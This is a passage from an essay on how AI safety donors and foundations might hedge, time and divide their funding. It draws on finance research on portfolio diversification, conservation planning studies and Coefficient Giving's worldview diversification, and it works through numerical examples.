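- **Forecasts.** Dickens took forecasts of artificial general intelligence from Metaculus, a forecasting site, and treated one divided by the years remaining as a rate of progress. The volatility was about 9% when he compared forecasters with one another, and 4% when he followed their combined forecast over time.

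Finding an investment that follows AI progress was harder. The average correlation between an industry's revenue and its share returns was about 0.2, and it fell almost to zero once Dickens subtracted the movements of the whole market. Semiconductor shares had a correlation of 0.17 with AI test scores, barely above the 0.15 for large US companies in general. He concluded that a simple hedge would have a correlation of 0.3 at best and that even a carefully built one probably couldn't exceed 0.5. A bank could in theory sell a contract that paid out when AI progress sped up, but he expected it to cost too much.

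Dickens then asked where a donor's next dollar should go. He compared the hedge with diversified portfolios, using borrowed money to bring each investment to a volatility of 30%. Hedging usually did worse. Even under optimistic assumptions, it did worse than a portfolio of shares chosen for features associated with high past returns. Whether it did better than a portfolio of the world's shares and bonds depended on his two estimates.

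| Volatility of AI progress | Correlation at which hedging wins |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 or more |
| 15% | 0.3 or more |
| 10% | 0.5 or more |
| Below 10% | No plausible correlation |

In each of the first three rows, the two numbers multiply to about 5%. Dickens assumed that the hedge had 25% volatility, so it is the better choice once its bonus reaches a little over one percentage point a year.

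He also tried a model in which donors' wealth keeps growing until transformative AI arrives. In that model, hedging was not the best use of the next dollar under any reasonable inputs, but a donor who could reallocate everything at once would still put roughly 4% to 16% of their investments into the hedge.

Other conditions can reverse Dickens's result. If the donor expects AI companies to beat the market, a lead of one percentage point can be enough to favor them over the world portfolio, though they might need a lead of ten points over the specially chosen shares. Dickens points out that buying shares for this reason is ordinary investing, not hedging. A donor who can't borrow should probably hedge, because most of the diversified portfolio's advantage comes from borrowing. That could apply to many small donors and cautious foundations. Borrowing is also dangerous. Dickens calculates that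 US shares bought with enough borrowed money to reach 30% volatility would have lost 96% of their value between 1929 and 1932.

Dickens's data are now old, and newer evidence strengthens the case for hedging. By his measure, Kokotajlo's move from late 2029 to mid 2028 was a jump of roughly 15 percentage points in one quarter. This is one person's forecast of one milestone, but it makes a yearly volatility of 4% hard to believe. Dickens also had trouble finding companies whose share prices depended mainly on AI. Anthropic has since gone public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, as Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Its shares may follow AI progress more closely than semiconductor shares did, but they have traded for only a few weeks.

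Dickens estimated a 70% chance that AI safety donors shouldn't hedge with their next dollar. He was least sure of his assumption that a dollar does more good when AI progresses faster.

### Whether early AI makes money more useful

Suppose a small donor with $1 million thinks early and late AI are equally likely. A broad fund would grow to $1.3 million in either case. An AI fund would grow to $2 million if AI comes early but shrink to $500,000 if it comes late. The AI fund is better if a dollar does more than about 1.14 times as much good when AI comes early as when it comes late.

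Safety money could easily be more useful if AI arrives early, since fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. But Dickens notes that if safety needs a certain amount of research, faster progress can make success so unlikely that extra money does less. Trammell suggests that AI shares might also boom because companies have AI under control, in which case safety money is less useful. Conversely, a frightening accident could lower share prices just as governments became willing to listen.

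The donor also needs time to sell the shares and spend the money. If a dollar would do twice as much good in the early-AI world, but the donor has only a 50% chance of spending it in time, the advantage disappears and the broad fund is the better investment. Share prices would have to rise well before AI became dangerous, which is more likely if AI improves gradually than if it improves suddenly.

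Cook and Corlouer (2022) modeled this timing problem for the Center on Long-Term Risk in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. Their model has a single funder that controls all the money for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder spends some on research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Both kinds of spending make the world better prepared. The chance of success rises with preparation along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

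Their results for average yearly spending between 2022 and 2030, as a share of the funder's money, were approximately:

| Median arrival of artificial general intelligence | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% to 6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that the field was spending at most 3% a year. With a median AI arrival date of 2030 and safety problems of medium difficulty, the best schedule did 39% better than spending a steady 4% a year. With a median of 2050 and hard safety problems, the improvement was less than 2%. The inputs are guesses, which Cook and Corlouer encourage readers to replace with their own.

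The funders most worried about early AI are the most likely to want mission hedging, but they should also be spending quickly, which leaves them little to invest. A funder that spends 30% of its remaining money each year has only 17% left after five years, before investment returns.

The model also includes a "fire alarm", a period just before AI arrives when the funder knows it is coming and can spend much faster. In the short version, the funder spends 10% of its money in six months, which raises the value of the best plan by 36%. In the long version, it spends 20% in a year, for a gain of 56%. Some savings are therefore very useful at the end, but most of the remaining money goes unspent in both versions. A hedge that doubled the funder's wealth during the alarm would increase the good it does by much less than 100%.

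Saving can still be right for a funder who expects AI soon. Cook and Corlouer find that it is right when success is currently unlikely, an achievable amount of preparation would make it much more likely, and other dangers are small. Influence over AI developers must also either matter little or not become much more expensive. They expect competition to make influence more expensive, so a funder who wants to affect laws or company policy has less reason to wait.

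### Donors who already own AI companies

The small donor also has to consider what other donors own. In 2022, Dickens assumed almost nobody was hedging AI progress, but AI safety funding may soon depend heavily on the value of two AI companies.

Anthropic's seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, which Pollard values at $112 billion at the flotation price. A month earlier, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the same pledge at the last private price, so its value rose by about 40% without anyone promising more. It could fall as quickly, and the founders can withdraw the pledge. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) also describes a programme that matches employees' donations by up to three to one. The company itself has promised shares worth about $75 billion at the flotation value, according to *Anthropic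 pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (Rao, 2026).

The OpenAI Foundation held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It made about $41 million in grants that year, or 0.02% of the value of those holdings.

Little of this wealth can have reached AI safety in 2026. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. Coefficient Giving is still the largest funder, and its main backers made their fortune from Facebook. Not all the new money will go to safety. AI resilience is only one of the OpenAI Foundation's three initial programmes, and Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, announce more than $125 million of the foundation's grants for medical and biological data.

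The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders are projected to give $6.84 billion a year for AI safety. If that projection proves right and all other donors together keep giving this year's total of about $1.8 billion, AI wealth would supply nearly four-fifths of the money. That share is far larger than the 4% to 16% that Dickens's second model would put into a hedge.

This can reverse the choice for the donor with $1 million. Suppose a dollar would do twice as much good in the early-AI world as in the late one if other donors were equally rich in both. If those donors hold only the AI fund, they will be four times as rich in the early-AI world. With logarithmic returns, a dollar then does only half as much good there as in the late-AI world, so the broad fund is much better. The broad fund is still slightly better if AI shares make up only half of the other donors' wealth. If AI shares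 make up all of it, the AI fund is better only when η is below about 0.4.

The same reasoning led Trammell to conclude that even one manager among a thousand shouldn't ignore what the others hold. He cites 2022 as a warning. That year, Meta and the software company Asana lost most of their value, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a major donor, collapsed. Money kept in safe bonds would have held its value just as grants became scarce.

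AI shares can fall without AI progress slowing down. Anthropic and OpenAI could lose customers to cheaper rivals while AI kept improving, or high interest rates could lower the price of every technology company. Safety work would then be as urgent as before, but its donors would be poorer. Protection against this case is valuable to a small donor regardless of their views on timelines.

Donors who want to hold the opposite of AI shares could bet that those shares will fall, but such bets usually lose money over time, and the possible loss has no limit. A participant in an online discussion about donors' investments suggests land, commodities and electricity producers instead, because they might do well in an AI boom without moving closely with AI shares in ordinary years. These investments would probably still fall in a recession, and donors would have to put billions of dollars into them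 to change the field's overall risk much. Most small donors only need to keep money they plan to give soon in something safe and buy no extra AI shares, since a broad share fund already includes many AI companies.

Anthropic employees who plan to donate have an even stronger reason to sell some of their shares when they can. If the company does badly, their donations will shrink at the same time as those of many colleagues.

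## Calculated shares, equal shares and separate budgets for rival views

An investor deciding how much to put into AI shares can estimate volatilities and correlations from decades of market prices. Grants have no market prices, so a funder who wants to calculate the best mix of projects has to estimate the inputs another way. Mean-variance analysis of 20 projects needs 20 expected returns, 20 variances and a covariance for each of the 190 pairs, or 230 figures in all. The total rises to 5,150 for 100 projects.

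Catastrophe prevention has almost none of the inputs these calculations need, because there are no past arrivals of transformative AI to learn from. Finance has far better data, and even there the results are often disappointing.

### Fourteen formulas against an equal split

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 14 methods of calculating the best portfolio with the simple rule of dividing the money equally among the available assets. The methods included Markowitz's and several that other economists had designed to cope with unreliable estimates. The comparison used seven sets of monthly returns, and each calculated portfolio was based only on past returns.

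In DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal's 2006 draft, *1/N*, none of the 14 methods consistently beat the equal split. The table shows monthly Sharpe ratios, which measure return per unit of risk. The ratio is the return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return.

| Assets | Markowitz's method with hindsight | Markowitz's method with past data only | Equal split |
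|---|---|---|---|
| US industry sectors | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| International share indexes | 0.21 | -0.07 | 0.13 |
| US shares grouped by size and value | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

With hindsight, Markowitz's method was much better than the equal split. With only the information an investor would have had at the time, it was much worse. Its recommendations were also wild. For the international indexes, the share of the money it put into the United States ranged from about -105,000% to +32,000%. (A negative share means selling borrowed assets.)

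The draft also works out how much data the method needs before it can be expected to win. In the easiest case, the investor already knows all the covariances and has to estimate only the expected returns. The number of months of data must then be more than

N / (S₁² - S₀²)

where N is the number of assets, S₁ is the Sharpe ratio of the truly best portfolio and S₀ is that of the equal split. With 25 assets and ratios of 0.15 and 0.12, for example, the investor needs about 3,100 months. When the covariances are unknown too, the draft's estimates for the US stock market are more than 3,000 months for 25 assets and more than 6,000 for 50, which is 250 and 500 years. Investors typically use five or ten years.

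The formula also shows that calculating shares is more worthwhile when there are few assets and when the best portfolio is much better than an equal split. Several of the methods did relatively well on the one dataset with only three assets. *Optimal Portfolio Size* (2025) likewise explains that a wider choice of assets can only help in theory, but in practice each new asset adds more numbers to estimate, and errors in those estimates hurt the results.

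Economists have kept trying to beat the equal split, and several have reported success. Li warns in *Sample Selection Bias and 1/N* that testing on only a few datasets can bias the result, and proposes comparing the methods across many. Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the 2009 study and gave their conclusion in their title, *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*.

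### Why the favourites are overestimated

Small errors do so much damage because the formula treats every estimated difference as real. DeMiguel and colleagues imagine two assets that both return 8% on average, with a standard deviation of 20% and a correlation of 0.99. The assets are nearly identical, so the investor should hold half of each. But if the investor mistakenly estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the formula recommends putting 635% of the money in the first and -535% in the second. The same mistake matters much less when the assets are less alike. At a correlation of 0.5, it would only change the split to 59/41.

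A funder can't hold a negative amount of a grant, so it can't go wrong on that scale, but it can still pick projects it has overestimated. Suppose 20 projects are all truly worth 10 units per million dollars, and the funder's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 3. The highest of the 20 estimates will be about 15.6 on average, so a funder that picks that project will get about 5.6 fewer units per million dollars than it expected.

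The usual remedy is shrinkage, which means moving each estimate towards a common average:

shrunk estimate = average + w × (estimate - average)

The weight w is the variance of the projects' true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. If true values also vary with a standard deviation of 3, then w is one half. The highest of 20 estimates will now average about 17.9, but the true value of the project behind it will average about 14, the same as the shrunk estimate.

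When all the estimates are equally unreliable, shrinkage lowers the funder's expectations without changing the ranking. It can change the ranking when some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose the average is 10 and true values again have a standard deviation of 3. A speculative project has an estimate of 20 with a standard error of 6, and a familiar one has an estimate of 16 with a standard error of 1.5. Their weights are 0.2 and 0.8, so the speculative project shrinks to 12 and the familiar one only to 14.8. Even a risk-neutral funder should prefer the familiar project, because it has the higher expected value once the funder allows for error.

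Shrinkage pulls estimates towards an average, and the funder also has to judge which group of projects should supply that average. In the stock market tests, shrinkage alone helped only slightly, because the adjusted estimates still relied too heavily on past returns. It worked better to ignore expected returns and choose the portfolio with the lowest variance, with negative holdings forbidden.

Funders shouldn't copy that one, because the portfolio of grants with the lowest variance is no grants at all.

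### What an equal split takes for granted

An equal split is a poor rule for grants too, and DeMiguel and colleagues say they used it as a benchmark, not as advice. The result depends on how the funder lists the options. If a funder lists "early-AI work" and "late-AI work", each gets half the money. If it lists technical research, company policy and computer security as three kinds of early-AI work, late-AI work gets a quarter, even though only the list has changed. An investor has a similar problem in deciding whether to split money equally among companies or among industries, but can at least start from the stock exchange's list of shares.

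Investors also compete to buy underpriced stocks, which raises their prices until they are no longer bargains, so an investor who holds a bit of everything usually gives up little expected return. Nobody bids up the price of an unusually good grant. If one of ten projects does ten times as much good per dollar as each of the others, and returns don't diminish, splitting the money equally among all ten achieves 81% less than funding the best project alone.

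### Covariances from a model

A funder without a price history could try to calculate covariances from a model. *Optimal portfolio design to reduce climate-related conservation uncertainty* (Ando and Mallory, 2012) did this for the Prairie Pothole Region, 64 million acres in the north-central United States where more than 200 species of migratory birds breed. Conservation groups buy land there to protect the wetlands, but nobody knows where the best wetlands will be once the climate has changed. In some scenarios the best waterfowl habitat moves east, so land there gains ecological value as land elsewhere in the region loses it.

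According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Prairie Portfolio*, Ando and Mallory divided the region into three and modelled several outcomes, such as 2°C and 4°C of warming, at different probabilities. At the same level of risk, their calculated portfolio achieved 15% more per dollar than an equal split, which Ando called "very inefficient". Compared with the land already protected, it could offer 21% less uncertainty or 6% more expected benefit.

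Ando and Mallory's result differs from the stock market results because the two studies measured different things. DeMiguel and colleagues chose portfolios using past data and scored them on what happened next. Ando and Mallory scored their portfolio on the same modelled futures that they used to choose it, so their 15% is the gain if the model is right. That makes it more like the column of Markowitz results with hindsight.

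The method itself would work for AI timelines. The funder estimates what each project would do in each scenario, gives each scenario a probability, and calculates the covariances from those figures. For 20 projects and four scenarios, this takes 80 payoffs and three probabilities (the fourth follows from the others), far fewer than 230 separate estimates. But the result accounts only for risks that appear in the scenarios. Because the earlier example has only two futures, projects E and L have a correlation of -1, and a 65/35 split between them seems to remove all risk. If the example included a third future in which both projects fail, the split would no longer do so.

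Conservationists have faced the same problem. Shah, Mallory and colleagues (2017) found in *Fine‐resolution conservation planning with limited climate‐change information* that having too few climate forecasts could reduce planners' expected return in the Prairie Pothole Region by as much as 30%.

In *Improving risk assessment for biodiversity conservation*, a reply to Ando and Mallory, Dunkel and Weber (2012) objected that global factors drive climate risks everywhere at once, and that extreme outcomes are more common than standard portfolio models allow. They also objected to variance as a measure of risk because it counts a surprisingly good result as just as bad as a surprisingly poor one, and they proposed measures that count only shortfalls. These criticisms apply at least as strongly to catastrophes.

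Ando, Fraterrigo and colleagues (2018), in *When portfolio theory can help environmental investment planning to reduce climate risk*, later checked 26 conservation cases and found the method "broadly but not universally useful". It worked best where outcomes were negatively correlated, where the second-best investment was almost as good as the best, or where several investments had fairly certain outcomes. AI work aimed at different timelines may well have negatively correlated outcomes. Whether the second-best investment is almost as good as the best depends on numbers that funders dispute, whereas conservationists have ecological models to help settle theirs.

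### Separate budgets for rival views

A funder who distrusts any single calculation might instead divide its money into separate budgets, one for each view of the world, with a manager who spends each budget on what seems best under that view. The best-known version comes from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky explained it in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). By a worldview he means a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. People disagree, for example, about whether chickens matter morally. Karnofsky estimated that campaigns against cages do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the best global health charities if a year of a chicken's life is worth as much as a year of a human's, and no good if chickens don't matter.

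Karnofsky says the organisation aims to be risk-neutral, and that a funder who fails to do any good suffers nothing comparable to an investor's bankruptcy, so he doesn't use portfolio theory to justify dividing the money. His first argument is diminishing returns. He guesses that in causes such as AI risk, ten times as much money would achieve only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget achieves 5 units of good when spent on the best one and 1 unit when spent on any of the others. Spending the whole budget on the best one would then achieve 10 units, while splitting it equally would achieve 14.

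This argument doesn't need separate budgets, though. Ten times the money for twice the good implies an η of about 0.7. If that holds at every level of spending, the share formula gives the best worldview ten times as much as each of the others, or 53% of the budget. The total is then 15.7, better than the equal split. A single calculation with diminishing returns can therefore justify spreading money widely and determine how widely to spread it. A commenter on *The train to crazy town* suggests this might be a more principled way to diversify than dividing money by worldview.

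Karnofsky's other arguments have more to do with buckets. He imagines people with different values who don't yet know which of them will be rich. They might agree that whoever gets the money will fund everyone's priorities until returns diminish. On his figures, the rich person would then lose about half of what they could have achieved by their own standards, and each of the others would gain far more. *Dividing Our Money Between Causes*, by Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, compares this to friends who buy lottery tickets and promise to split any winnings.

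Karnofsky also gives practical reasons. Staff with experience in many causes can expand whichever one later looks best, and a funder that works on several can judge its record sooner. If ten causes each have an independent 10% chance of a big success, the funder has a 65% chance of seeing at least one, compared with 10% if it picks a single cause. This lower variance is useful even to a risk-neutral funder because it helps the funder learn. He adds that the approach makes sense only for large funders, not for someone giving $100 or even $100,000 a year.

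Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, a newer statement based partly on the 2016 one, relies more on moral philosophy. It says that worldviews may have no common scale, so the organisation generally allocates money according to how credible it finds each one. The organisation accepts that it will therefore "fail to maximize impact by any single standard". It directed over $1 billion in 2025, according to Berger (2026) in *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Berger is relaxed about the lack of a rigorous theory, saying in an interview quoted in *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification*, "I just trust philosophy a little bit less."

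The argument about values doesn't extend easily to AI timelines. Coefficient Giving names four worldviews, which concern global health and wellbeing, catastrophic risk, scientific progress and animals. Two people who disagree about whether AI will arrive in 2029 or 2045 can both hold the catastrophic-risk worldview. They want the same thing but disagree about a fact. In an update published a year after Karnofsky's essay, Open Philanthropy asked whether to treat worldviews as agents with different goals, who can make deals, or as beliefs with probabilities. For timelines, treating them as beliefs seems right. The exception is a dispute about method, because someone who thinks AI forecasts are worthless won't accept a calculation that starts by averaging them.

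### When buckets match the calculation

In mean-variance analysis, as in any calculation of expected value, the funder combines everything it believes about timelines and projects into one joint probability distribution, and then chooses what to fund. If the funder instead splits its money into buckets, each bucket's manager uses a separate distribution, and nobody combines them.

Under some conditions, separate budgets and the share formula give the same split. Suppose returns are logarithmic, work for each world has equal conditional impact, and every project helps in only one world. The formula then divides spending in proportion to probability, so 70/30 odds give a 70/30 split. Separate budgets of 70% and 30% give the same result, because each manager is sure of one world and spends everything on work for it. The same holds for any number of worlds.

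Moderate departures from these conditions do little harm as long as the projects stay separate. If η is 0.5 instead of 1, the best split is 84/16, but a funder with 70/30 buckets does only as badly as if it had lost 3% of its budget and split the rest optimally. If η is 2, the loss is about 4%. If returns are logarithmic but late-AI work has twice the conditional impact, the loss is about 6%.

Buckets can even do better than a calculation if the calculation uses bad numbers. Suppose early and late AI are equally likely, returns are logarithmic, and someone estimates that late-AI work has ten times the conditional impact of early-AI work, but the funder doesn't know whether to believe the estimate. The table shows the equivalent loss of budget from three ways of dividing the money, with the early-AI share listed first.

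| Method | Split | Loss if the two kinds of work are equally effective | Loss if the estimate is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buckets sized by probability | 50/50 | 0% | 32% |
| Calculation that takes the estimate at face value | 9/91 | 43% | 0% |
| Calculation that shrinks tenfold to about threefold | 24/76 | 15% | 7% |

Buckets limit the effect of one mistaken estimate, much as the ban on negative holdings did in the stock market tests. But they do this by ignoring the estimate completely, while shrinking the estimate would keep some of its information.

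### When buckets miss the best project

The serious losses arise when some projects help in more than one world. Suppose early and late AI are equally likely, and a funder can choose between three projects. The first does 10 units of good per million dollars if AI comes early and nothing if it comes late. The second does the reverse. The third does 6 units in both worlds. In a single calculation, the third project has an expected value of 6 and the others have 5 each, so the funder picks the third.

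Suppose two managers have $1 million each. The manager who is sure AI will come early picks the early project, because it would then achieve 10 units and the shared project only 6. The manager who is sure AI will come late picks the late project for the same reason. Together they achieve 10 units whether AI comes early or late, but they would have achieved 12 if both had chosen the shared project. Their choices therefore lead to a worse outcome by both managers' standards, and neither caution nor moral disagreement can justify it.

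Neither manager has a reason to switch to the shared project alone. If only the early manager switches, the total in the early-AI world falls from 10 to 6. If only the late manager switches, it rises to 16. Each would therefore like the other to switch but would rather not switch themselves, which is a prisoner's dilemma within a single foundation. To fix this, the managers need a binding agreement, or a boss who can see both budgets and make a single calculation.

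This can happen even when the managers aren't certain. In this example, anyone who gives their preferred world more than a 60% chance will choose the specialised project. So a funder who gives equal weight to a forecaster who says 90% and one who says 10% should fund the shared project, while separate buckets would fund only specialised projects. If the forecasters said 55% and 45%, both managers would choose the shared project on their own.

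Conservation planning offers a parallel. Ando, Howlader and Mallory show in *Diversifying to Reduce Conservation Outcome Uncertainty in Multiple Environmental Objectives* that planning for several environmental goals together is more efficient because the planner can use information about how the goals are correlated.

Buckets also undervalue research into which view is right. If the funder could learn when AI will arrive before spending its money, it could pick the correct specialised project and get 10 units per million instead of 6, so it should be willing to give up as much as 40% of its budget to find out. A manager who is already certain of the answer would pay nothing for this research. The same commenter on *The train to crazy town* complains that people spend a lot of time discussing how to divide money under uncertainty but fund very little work to reduce it.

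### Projects that are useful on every timeline

The three-project example seems to favour work that is useful whenever AI arrives, and some recent advice is similar. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise decision-makers to prepare for a range of futures rather than plan around a single best guess of the date, and to look for flexible strategies that can withstand shocks. Among other measures, they recommend ongoing independent testing of AI capabilities and more technical expertise in government, both of which could help on any timeline.

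Cotton-Barratt had warned against one version of this in his 2017 talk. He thought that doing things that seem "generically good" on all timelines was a bad strategy, because people notice some opportunities only when they picture a particular scenario. Someone asking what would help if AI arrived within ten years might think of asking the officials who will be in charge what they need, which probably wouldn't occur to someone asking what would help "at some point". He recommended that people have one main scenario in mind for most projects, then check that they aren't doing harm in the others.

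His warning is about how people find projects, which comes before the choice in the three-project example. Suppose that thinking hard about early AI leads people to a fourth project, which does 9 units of good if AI arrives early and still does 4 if it arrives late.

| Project | Good done if AI is early | Good done if AI is late | Expected good, 30% chance of early AI | 50% chance | 70% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
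| Generic | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Early only | 10 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Late only | 0 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Designed for early AI, with some later use | 9 | 4 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 |

The generic project was the best of the original three at even odds. Once the fourth is added, at least one other project is as good or better, whatever the odds. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a funder shouldn't stop at the first project that looks robust, or judge a project only by its main scenario. A bucket manager who was certain of early AI, for example, would choose the early-only project over the fourth.

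Sarma and colleagues take a similar view, saying that planning for difficult futures often produces tools that also work in easier ones. This is a reason to design for a specific hard case and then count the benefits in other cases too. The approach suits some projects better than others. A system for detecting dangerous AI capabilities that engineers build in a hurry for 2028 may still be useful in 2040 if someone keeps updating it, but a briefing for the current government probably won't be.

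Some work seems useful whichever timeline is right. Cotton-Barratt's example is helping people in the field to reason well together, partly by telling one another the real reasons for their beliefs, even if the reason is that they read something in a blog post by someone clever. He thought this mattered most if AI was far away, because good habits of thought build up over decades, but that it would also help in the short term. Better reasoning would also improve the estimates that any of these calculations depend on.
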